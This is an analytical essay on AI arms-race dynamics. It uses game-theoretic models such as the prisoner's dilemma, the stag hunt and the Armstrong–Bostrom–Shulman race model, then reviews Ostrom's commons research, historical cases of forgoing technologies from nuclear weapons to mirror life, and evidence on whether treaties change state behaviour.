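*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's capability, multiplied by a number for the intensity of the rivalry. A state that pauses alone to work on safety falls behind, so every state cuts that work to the minimum it can get away with. This conclusion follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for a disaster such as losing control of AI. The paper leaves it out on the grounds that strategic defeat is an immediate risk, while losing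 control is a prospective one. The prisoner's dilemma would not describe the choice of a government that feared the disaster more than defeat.

### Playing more than once

Laboratories and states usually meet again. Suppose Ash and Birch play round after round and agree to restrain themselves. If either catches the other racing, both race from then on, an arrangement known as a grim trigger. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a laboratory puts on the next round compared with this one. It is below 1 because people are impatient and because the game might end. Suppose also that cheating goes undetected for k rounds.

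A laboratory that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets 5 in each of the first k rounds and 1 in every round after that, which is worth

[5(1 − δ^k) + δ^k] / (1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^k, or δ^k ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30. Cheating is worth 28.7 if it is detected after six rounds and 30.9 if it is detected after seven, so the agreement holds only if cheating is detected within six rounds. At δ = 0.7, the limit is one round. A company that expects somebody to win the AI race permanently within a few years puts little weight on later rounds, so its δ is low. Below δ = 1/2, the agreement fails even if all cheating is detected after one round.

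Inspectors don't usually work to a fixed delay. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, derives the condition for an agreement in which they have some chance, ψ, of catching a cheat in each round. If G is what a player gains in one round by cheating, and v is what the agreement is worth to it per round, a grim trigger holds when

(1 − δ)G ≤ δψv.

For Ash and Birch, G and v are both 2, so at δ = 0.9 a one-in-nine chance of detection per round is enough to deter cheating, even though detection would take nine rounds on average. Random inspection does better than a known delay of seven rounds because the cheat risks detection in every round.

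Dasdan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. In practice they would, and under a grim trigger a single false alarm ends cooperation permanently. If inspectors wrongly accused somebody in one round out of twenty, the agreement would collapse after about twenty rounds on average, even if nobody cheated.

### The stag hunt

Ash's best choice would depend on Birch's if the lone racer got 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a year's lead brings in few customers. Ash would restrain itself if Birch did, preferring 3 to 2, but would still race if Birch raced, preferring 1 to 0. This is the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a hare.

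The outcome is stable if both laboratories restrain themselves or if both race, since neither gains by changing course alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If Ash thinks that Birch will restrain itself with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to Ash and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is at least as good when p is at least 1/2. Raising each laboratory's confidence in the other's restraint from 40% to 60% would therefore end the race, even if the payoffs stayed the same. The thirty families who wanted to keep phones out of the class were in a stag hunt, because each would have kept the pact if it had been confident that the others would.

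Hassabis's answer at Davos fits a stag hunt, in which a company would pause if it were certain that everyone else would. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would race even then. But it would also have good reason to say publicly that it wanted a joint pause, since it would lose nothing by saying so and might slow a rival down. The exchange is therefore weak evidence about which game the companies are in.

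It is just as hard to tell why rivals race from what they do. States might arm because arming is better whatever the others do, or only because they expect the others to arm. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races both ways in 1978, as Dasdan points out. The factories and budgets look the same in either case.

### How danger changes the game

The first payoffs, in which a lone racer gets 5, change if racing might cause a disaster that hurts both laboratories. D is the expected loss to each of them whenever anyone races, which is the chance of the disaster multiplied by how bad it would be. For example, a 10% chance of losing 20 gives D = 2. The lone racer now gets 5 − D, two racers get 1 − D each, and a laboratory that holds back while the other races gets −D.

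Against a Birch that restrains itself, racing beats restraint only if 5 − D is more than 3. Once D reaches 2 it no longer does, and the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. At exactly 2, Ash would have to be certain of Birch. Beyond that, restraint pays when

p ≥ 1 / (D − 1),

so Ash needs 50% confidence at D = 3, 25% at D = 5 and only 10% at D = 11. The more dangerous both laboratories think the race is, the less they need to trust each other.

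Each side acts on its own estimate of the danger, and the estimates may differ. Suppose Ash puts D at 5 and Birch puts it at 0.5. Birch will race whatever Ash does. Ash knows this and expects −4 if it races and −5 if it doesn't, so it races too. One side that is confident the danger is low is therefore enough to start a race. The other side will join even if it sincerely thinks disaster is likely, so an executive who warns about AI while building it isn't necessarily a hypocrite.

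In this example, holding back alone is never worthwhile, however great the danger, because the loss comes anyway. But if a second racer would raise the expected loss by more than the 1 point that racing gains, Ash should hold back even while Birch races.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a richer model. Two firms choose how fast to develop a technology, up to a maximum speed of 1, while safety research advances at a steady speed g. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm is ahead of safety, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the disaster rate, suitably averaged over a race, compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

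With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At rates between these cutoffs, the firms may either both race or both keep pace with safety research, as in a stag hunt. At a rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing. Above 1, a race by both firms is no longer stable, because even a brief slowdown raises a firm's earnings. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because it shortens the wait for a firm that holds back for safety.

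Below 0.5, the firms race and have no coordination problem, because both earn more when they both race than when they both pace. In the model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. A risk that is small next to those profits might be intolerable to everybody else, and only somebody outside the industry could reduce it, because more trust between the firms would not.

A problem similar to the undetected rounds arises in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, because companies often hide their newest models until release. An agreement backed by a grim trigger survives only if this delay stays below a maximum length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten it by letting outsiders follow their internal work, and name METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as a possible observer.

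*Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper, assumes that a firm stops for good, while the later model lets it slow down and speed up again. A firm whose rival has stopped should also stop once further development adds less to its profits, in percentage terms, than it adds to the chance of disaster. For example, it should stop if another month of development would raise all future profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of ruin. When firms see each other's decisions immediately, they never go beyond the point where both should stop under this rule. But they may go further if each suspects that the other might be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by changing alone) ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might stop immediately or never.

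Being able to see a rival stop can undermine an agreement to stop. Fudenberg and Koh explain that each firm would like to stop second. When news travels faster, a firm loses less by waiting until it is sure its rival has stopped. At moderate levels of trust, this temptation can ruin an agreement that would have held if the firms could not observe each other. If news travels faster still, the agreement holds again.

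States differ in strength more than Ash and Birch do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states expect little harm from losing control, both race. As the harm they expect rises, each becomes willing to pause if it trusts the other to do the same, and eventually both pause out of self-interest. But at some levels of expected harm, the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake, and the pause then gives the lead to the less cautious state.

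Roussel and colleagues think a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts and the public increasingly see the danger. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. Their polls are mostly American, and one found 64% in favour of waiting until superintelligence is demonstrably safe. But in the model, the outcome depends on the opinions of two governments, and a survey of the public in one country is weak evidence of what either government thinks.

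One experiment gives some reason to doubt that greater danger is enough to slow people down. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices added to the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

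Players took about as many unsafe steps when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. But a player was more likely to choose unsafe development after the rival had just done so, and players who had fallen behind took more risks than those in front. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after the effects they had planned to test failed to appear, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on these findings. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas D hits everybody. Still, the results suggest that people in a race may pay more attention to their rival than to the size of the risk.

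### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The larger μ is, the more the outcome depends on skill rather than on skipping precautions.

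A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model has three versions. In one, no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. In another, each team knows only its own skill, and in the last everyone knows everyone's. Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

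| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity halved, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Skill counts for more, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Three of the results are unsurprising. The race is safer when skill matters more, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. It is also safer when teams mind losing less, and usually when there are fewer of them. More teams can make the race safer, however, when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

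Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. In the top row, a team that knows nothing about anyone's skill raises its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points if it cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9. But this also adds a 10% chance of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain, so it takes full precautions. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader knows exactly how close the runner-up is. It sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, e, because at any higher level the runner-up would benefit from cutting its own precautions enough to win. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity and the importance of skill are both low, full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own skill, but total ignorance is always at least as safe as either.

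The teams in this model race once, so they have no agreement to keep and no later round in which to punish a cheat. They are harmed by knowing how skilled a rival is. When rivals face each other repeatedly, however, restraint depends on knowing whether a rival is racing, so it would be a mistake to conclude that rivals should hide information from each other. These two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, since an inspector who checks that a laboratory is keeping an agreement will probably also learn how skilled it is.

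Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is never worse for a team than a rival's victory at full enmity. That limit seems strange for a disaster that might kill the team along with everyone else. If disaster could be worse than that, all the teams would be more careful, just as Ash and Birch are when D is larger.

### Moloch and the commons

Outside universities, most people who know this argument met it in "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is a god of child sacrifice whom Allen Ginsberg made a symbol of modern civilisation in his poem *Howl*. Alexander uses the name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone inside it hates it. He describes people competing for one thing who can gain an edge by giving up something else they value. Those who do so prosper, and the rest have to follow or drop out. Everyone ends up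 in about the same relative position as before, but without the thing they gave up.

Alexander gives fourteen examples of such competition, among them arms races, sweatshops and fish farms that pollute a shared lake. He thinks four things have kept it from destroying everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He argues that technology weakens the physical limits and may in time undo the other three. For instance, an employer who can use machines no longer has to offer conditions that workers will accept.

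Alexander's essay shows the pattern very well, but it puts different games under one name. A fish farmer who saves money by running without a filter, whatever the neighbours do, is in a prisoner's dilemma, and the farmers need someone to enforce a rule. Alexander also imagines a country where every citizen must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day and help to kill anyone who refuses. Everybody there would stop at once if they were sure the others would, so they mostly need to find out what their neighbours think.

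Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, when niceness might win even if they are 95% selfish. In the example, if Ash gives Birch's payoff a twentieth of the weight of its own, racing against a restrained Birch is still worth 5, and restraint is worth only 3.15. Ash would have to care about Birch two-thirds as much as about itself before it held back. But if the lone racer's payoff were 3.1, a twentieth would be enough. A little goodwill can therefore change the decision only when the gain from racing is small.

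The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, found that people who share a natural resource can often manage it themselves. Economists had long assumed that people sharing a pasture or a fishery would ruin it unless a government or a private owner took charge. Ostrom and her colleagues reviewed hundreds of case studies. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had worked out their own rules about who could fish where, while the other 11 had no organisation at all.

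Her laboratory experiments show that cooperation depends heavily on the setting. Eight people each chose how many tokens to put into a shared resource, and the returns fell as they overused it. They would have earned the most by putting in 36 tokens in total, but theory predicted they would put in 64. When they couldn't talk, they put in even more. When they could talk, they overused the resource less and earned more, though nobody could enforce a promise. Standard theory predicts that such talk has no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, so people are evidently better at cooperating than the theory implies.

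No single rule explained which groups succeeded, but the lasting ones had several conditions in common:

- clear limits on who may use the resource and where it ends
- rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits
- a say in the rules for most of the people they affect
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences
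- a quick and cheap way to settle disputes
- a government that recognises the users' right to make rules
- for large systems, smaller organisations nested inside bigger ones

A later review of more than a hundred studies found that about two-thirds supported the list. Ostrom and her colleagues found no group that relied on a grim trigger. Small penalties make sense if monitors sometimes accuse the wrong person, since a fisher who pays an unfair fine will probably still fish under the same rules next year.

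States that might slow an AI race meet some of these conditions. Few are near the frontier, so it is fairly clear which would have to take part. They have the right to make their own rules, help write any treaty they join, and can start with mild penalties such as trade restrictions. What they give up is less likely to match what they gain, because the leader loses more by stopping than a laggard does. They also have no quick, cheap court for disputes about AI and no government above them. The largest gap is monitoring. A farmer can see a neighbour's ditch from his own field, but a government can't easily see what a foreign laboratory is training.

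The leading AI companies come closer on some points, since they are few, their heads know one another, and they operate under governments that could enforce a shared rule. But newcomers with enough money can join them, and the companies have few mild penalties to use on each other. Fishers often had the right to organise, but AI companies may not, because competition law could treat an agreement to slow down as a cartel.

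Fishers and farmers don't know where the resource they share ends, but fishers can see their catches shrink and farmers can see a canal run low, so they can correct a bad rule the following season. Nobody yet knows how capable an AI system must be before it becomes dangerous, and rivals who find out by causing a catastrophe may not get a chance to correct their rules.

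## Have powerful technologies been stopped or slowed before?

People have delayed or dropped many technologies that once looked promising. Matthijs Maas, who worked on AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, set out to collect cases because he thought others were too pessimistic about holding technology back. In comments on an online forum, he said he had about 160 candidate cases. He rated each one for how strong the restraint was and how well it might carry over to AI, but he called the ratings subjective and said many cases needed much more work.

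*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) presents a sample of his 160 cases but doesn't explain how he searched for them or what qualified a case for the list, so they are best treated as leads to check. They also can't be turned into a rate, because nobody has counted the technologies that people considered over the same centuries and went on to build.

Maas sorts the cases into delay, non-pursuit (people imagined a technology and chose not to build it) and abandonment (they started and then gave up). In some of the delays, nobody decided to hold the technology back. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which was introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors did not invest in mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas says early electric cars lost to petrol cars because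 buyers thought petrol more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries' short range would explain much of that too.

The abandoned projects are just as varied. Risk and cost ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft, and a committee killed OGAS, a planned Soviet computer network. The United States did carry out another project on Maas's list, Project Westford. In 1963 it put half a billion copper needles into orbit to bounce radio signals off them. The needles worked, but communications satellites soon did the job better.

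### Abandoned nuclear programmes

In his essay, Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says that states abandoned most of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so 71% to 76% of the programmes left the states behind them without a bomb.

A state can be said to have considered nuclear weapons when it did little more than set up a committee and carry out a feasibility study, but some states went much further. Sweden worked seriously towards a bomb after the Second World War and gave up in the 1960s. South Africa built six and took them apart around 1990. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programmes in the 1970s and 1980s under pressure from the United States, which also helped to protect them. Iraq's programme ended because Iraq lost the 1991 war and international inspectors dismantled what was left.

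Only some of these governments chose freely, and several could partly rely on a powerful friend that had its own bomb. South Africa had no such friend, but by 1990 Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the white government expected to hand over power. The record shows that states able to build a decisive weapon don't always do so, but not that the whole world can forgo one, because other states kept the weapon that these states gave up.

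### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. *Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, examines the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Iraq and Egypt, though there is less evidence for Egypt's. The United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq tested such weapons, but no state has deployed them.

Radiological weapons looked promising at first. In May 1941 an American government report on uranium listed three possible military uses of fission, and put radioactive material dropped from aeroplanes ahead of submarine engines and bombs. *Death Dust*, Kaplan's interview about the book of the same title, explains what went wrong. The Americans chose tantalum-182 as their material but had no dedicated plant to produce it, because plutonium for ordinary nuclear bombs had priority.

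Radioactive decay was also a problem. An army that wants to keep an enemy out of an area needs a substance that stays dangerous for at least several weeks but not much more than a year, and such a substance also decays in storage. Tantalum-182 loses half its radioactivity about every 115 days, so a stockpile would have about a ninth of it left after a year.

Radiological weapons lost funding to chemical weapons, which were better established, and to nuclear weapons, which were far more powerful. British interest largely ended when Britain tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1952. The Soviet programme ran for about a decade from 1947 and declined once its senior advocates had gone.

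American spies also failed to notice how large the Soviet programme was, which reduced the pressure to compete. Ignorance of a rival's work slowed this race, as it did in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, though for a different reason. The two governments later drafted a treaty to ban radiological weapons but could not get it adopted. They had stopped trying to build the weapons long before then, so the treaty can't explain why.

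### Teller's 10-gigaton bomb

In July 1954 the physicist Edward Teller told the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers that his laboratory at Livermore was working on two bombs. According to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), one, called Gnomon, would have had the force of 1,000 megatons, or a billion tons of TNT, and would have set off the other, Sundial, at 10,000 megatons. A later study suggested that a bomb of Sundial's size, exploded 28 miles up, could start fires across an area as big as France.

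*In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes minutes that record one adviser's shock that the proposed bomb "would contaminate the earth". The chairman, Isidor Rabi, called the proposal an advertising stunt. The plans went a little further than the drawing board, contrary to Maas's account. Livermore had produced at least 40 reports on Gnomon by March 1955 and planned to test a prototype in 1956, though the test never took place.

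The Air Force later looked at bombs of up to 1,000 megatons. Its staff concluded that using one might be feasible but not desirable, because the fallout might not stay inside the enemy's borders. In April 1959, the Air Force's council put off taking a position.

Large bombs are also inefficient. A bomb's damage radius grows with the cube root of its explosive force. In Wellerstein's figures, a 10-megaton bomb does medium damage out to 9.4 miles and a 100-megaton bomb out to 20.3 miles. The larger bomb damages 4.7 times the area but weighs roughly ten times as much. Ten of the smaller bombs could damage more than twice as much ground for the same weight, and they are easier to deliver.

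In 1963 the United States chose a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere over developing very large bombs. It could not have both, because bombs with fireballs several miles across cannot be tested underground. American laboratories still kept equipment ready for a 50- to 100-megaton test for about a decade in case the Soviet Union broke the treaty.

Wellerstein concludes that neither side held back out of horror at the size of the explosion. In 1960 the American stockpile held some 20,000 megatons, equal to two of Teller's Sundial bombs, spread across tens of thousands of smaller weapons. Sundial is therefore a better example of states rejecting a clumsy weapon than of states limiting their destructive power.

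### Cloning and gene editing

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Many countries banned the cloning of human babies within a few years, although the US Congress never agreed on a federal ban. A company linked to a UFO religion claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never let anyone test the child.

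Human cloning has probably been possible for some time, though a terrible number of pregnancies would fail. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported that they had used 21 surrogate mothers to produce two healthy cloned monkeys. A doctor who tried this with women would risk prison and disgrace in most places, and would have few customers, since donors and ordinary fertility treatment already help most people who want a child. A state wouldn't gain anything soon either, a point Barnett and colleagues make when they treat cloning as an exception.

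Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. In 2015 an international summit of scientists called it irresponsible to create such children until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whom he had edited as embryos, using the tool CRISPR to disable a gene that HIV usually needs to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm.

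A third edited child was born later, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. A norm among scientists had failed to stop one man with a modest laboratory, and the authorities found out too late to prevent the births. But his announcement didn't start a race, because he had gained nothing that other scientists or governments needed to match. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money to study embryo editing, so the restraint may last only while the method looks unsafe.

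### The Asilomar conference

In the 1970s, scientists held back from some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, even though many of them wanted to do the work. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked biologists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, because they feared creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or caused cancer. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976.

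The pause lasted about seven months. It worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on the same public funders, and nobody had to give up the technology permanently. It also had little effect on competition between companies, because hardly any were in the field yet.

Genentech, founded in 1976, got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978. This was easier because the strictest rules on human genes didn't cover DNA that chemists had built from scratch. As the feared accidents failed to occur, the government relaxed most of the rules. The Asilomar conference is a good example of steering a technology and delaying it briefly, but it is weak evidence about whether scientists could have held out for twenty years. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, just as the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme that would use the same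 techniques.

### Encryption

The American government had much less success with encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export mass-market software only with weak keys. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys.

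Both efforts failed. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. His supporters later printed the source code as a book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it back into computers. Few people bought Clipper phones, especially after a researcher found a flaw in the design in 1994. Software companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors, and courts began to treat computer code as speech. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the export limits.

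A program is only information, so one copy outside the country was enough to defeat the export rules on encryption. Banks and shops also needed encryption to do business online, and weak encryption was inadequate because students could break it in a few hours. The public also disliked the rules, whereas most restraint relies on some public dislike of the technology.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can take left-handed or right-handed forms, but life almost always uses only one form of each. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that one could be created in 10 to 30 years.

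WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains why mirror bacteria could be dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might escape them all, and most antibiotics would not work on it. Doctors might in time develop drugs and vaccines for people, but probably not for every crop and wild animal that the bacterium could infect.

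In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that they were safe. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several of these scientists had worked towards mirror life before they decided against it. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the European Union, the United States and China had all funded projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019, but that no group is known to be building a mirror organism now.

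Not everyone accepts the case for a moratorium. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that some researchers think it unwise to raise the alarm before anyone has shown that a mirror organism is feasible or dangerous. But waiting for proof may be unsafe, which weakens their objection. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment, and that there would be few reliable warning signs before it.

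The world would also lose little by not creating mirror bacteria. Their main suggested benefit is a cheap way to make mirror molecules, which last longer in the body and could be good drugs. WHO thinks chemists may be able to make enough of these molecules without the bacteria.

It is harder to agree on where research should stop. Mirror molecules are useful and mostly harmless by themselves, but each advance in making them also brings a mirror cell closer. Some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the part of the cell that builds proteins. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel at which the adviser Gérard Escher favoured a few clear, narrow red lines over a sweeping global framework. A brief from the United Nations University calls for a dedicated global forum to define such lines. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would begin with a code of conduct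 and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

Funders can act sooner than treaty negotiators. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that some research should not happen "domestically or abroad in any circumstance" and bars federal money for the areas it defines as riskiest. But a funding ban can't stop a scientist with private money or another government's support.

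Kalra and colleagues advise the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. A second mirror bacterium would not protect anyone from the first, so the advice makes sense here, though it would be strange for most weapons. In terms of the game between Ash and Birch, each side does better by holding back whatever the other does, as long as both believe the warnings. Kalra and colleagues therefore worry about people who don't believe the warnings, or who think they could control the organism or use it as a weapon.

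The restraint on building mirror cells has lasted two years so far, but such cells are probably at least ten years away. The restraint will be seriously tested when many laboratories could build one and one of them could profit from trying.

### Conditions for restraint

The table compares the cases on five conditions that might make restraint easier or harder. The entries are judgements, and reasonable people could disagree with some of them.

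| Technology | Good substitute? | Quick advantage to a defector? | Visible footprint? | Few actors? | Public aversion? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | For some states, an ally's bomb | Yes | Large | Yes | Mixed | Most programmes dropped; nine states armed |
| Radiological weapons | Yes | No | Partial | Yes | Little, as work was secret | Tested, never deployed |
| 10-gigaton bomb | Yes | No | Large if tested | Yes | Yes, to fallout | Never built |
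| Human cloning | For most parents | No | Small | No | Strong | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable gene editing | Usually | No | Small | No | Strong | Three births in China, no rush to follow |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | No | Some, in scientific credit | Small | Yes | Mixed | Seven-month pause, then rules |
| Strong encryption | No | Yes, in trade | Almost none | No | No | Controls failed |
| Mirror life | Probably | No | Small | For now | Strong among scientists | Nobody known to be building it |

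In cases where restraint has lasted for decades, a defector had little to gain quickly. Cloning was restrained even though it was neither easy to detect nor limited to a few actors, so those two conditions seem to matter less when the quick gain is small. They matter more when the advantage is large. Nuclear programmes need reactors or enrichment plants that other states can often detect, which gave the United States time to put pressure on South Korea and Taiwan. Encryption had none of the conditions that favour restraint.

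Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, which could combine in 32 ways even if each were either present or absent. The conditions also tend to occur together. For example, people more readily feel aversion to a technology when they have a substitute, so it is hard to tell whether disgust or the alternative offered by fertility clinics did more to prevent human cloning.

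Maas suggests that other factors also helped, such as a long, uncertain development path with nothing profitable to sell along the way. In 2022, he thought AI mostly lacked these advantages.

### Two biases in the record

A technology that nobody built leaves few traces, so any list probably misses many cases of restraint. Potter and colleagues found that even projects that employed government scientists for years left few traces. Britain closed its files on radiological weapons in 2018 without explanation and reopened them two years later. Some inspectors who had investigated Iraq's weapons did not know the details of its radiological work or could barely remember it. When Wellerstein obtained some of the Gnomon reports, censors had removed nearly every word except the dates and numbers.

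Maas adds that people tend to explain away the cases they do find. If a government drops a promising weapon because of its risks, later observers may assume that the weapon could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to get it.

But sometimes the weapon really was no good, and counting its abandonment as restraint makes restraint look more common than it is. Radiological weapons decayed in storage and did little that chemical weapons could not do. A government that gives up a bad weapon is just avoiding wasted money. The same doubt applies to nuclear-powered aircraft and much else on Maas's list.

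The two biases push the count in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. For judging whether rivals can forgo a technology they badly want, the reasons in each case matter more than the total. The best evidence of those reasons is a document written before the decision, in which the people in charge say what they expect to gain and why they might still refuse it. The evidence for the Air Force's doubts about the 1,000-megaton bomb, which concerned fallout and the difficulty of testing it, is weaker because Wellerstein takes them from an internal Air Force history written in 1967, eight years after the council put off taking a position.

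### Has anyone given up a decisive advantage?

Barnett and colleagues say that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. A stricter version of this claim is that nobody has ever forgone a technology whose advantage was quick, decisive and impossible to get another way. Cloning, radiological weapons and Teller's bomb are not counterexamples, because each lacked at least one of those features.

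The history of the hydrogen bomb supports this claim. In 1949 Rabi and the physicist Enrico Fermi urged the United States not to build the bomb. In a passage that Wellerstein quotes, they warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". Many of the government's other scientific advisers also opposed a crash programme. But the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

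South Africa comes closest to a counterexample to the claim that states do not give up a decisive advantage. It dismantled working nuclear weapons although it had no ally whose protection could replace them and no neighbour that could have forced it to disarm. Defenders of the claim can answer that the bombs no longer offered a decisive advantage once the threat from Angola had receded, and they are probably right. But the claim cannot be tested if its defenders may decide after every case of restraint that the advantage was too small.

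A fair test of the claim would use what leaders believed at the time. The counterexample would be a technology that several rival governments each believed was feasible, had no substitute, and would give its first owner a decisive lead within a few years, yet all went without for a generation. None of the cases here fits that description.

This is weaker support for the claim than it sounds, because very few technologies have ever met the conditions. Suppose there have been three since 1940: the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile. If leaders had a 50% chance of forgoing each one, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that they built all three.

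## Do international treaties change what states do?

Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of very few. In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman and Mathieu Poirier, who study global health and law in Canada, published the broadest study so far of whether treaties work. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the team analysed 53 treaties.

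Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. They report no measurable effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, and a few treaties seemed to do harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which is not about children, to less. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, since little happens to them if they break the rules.

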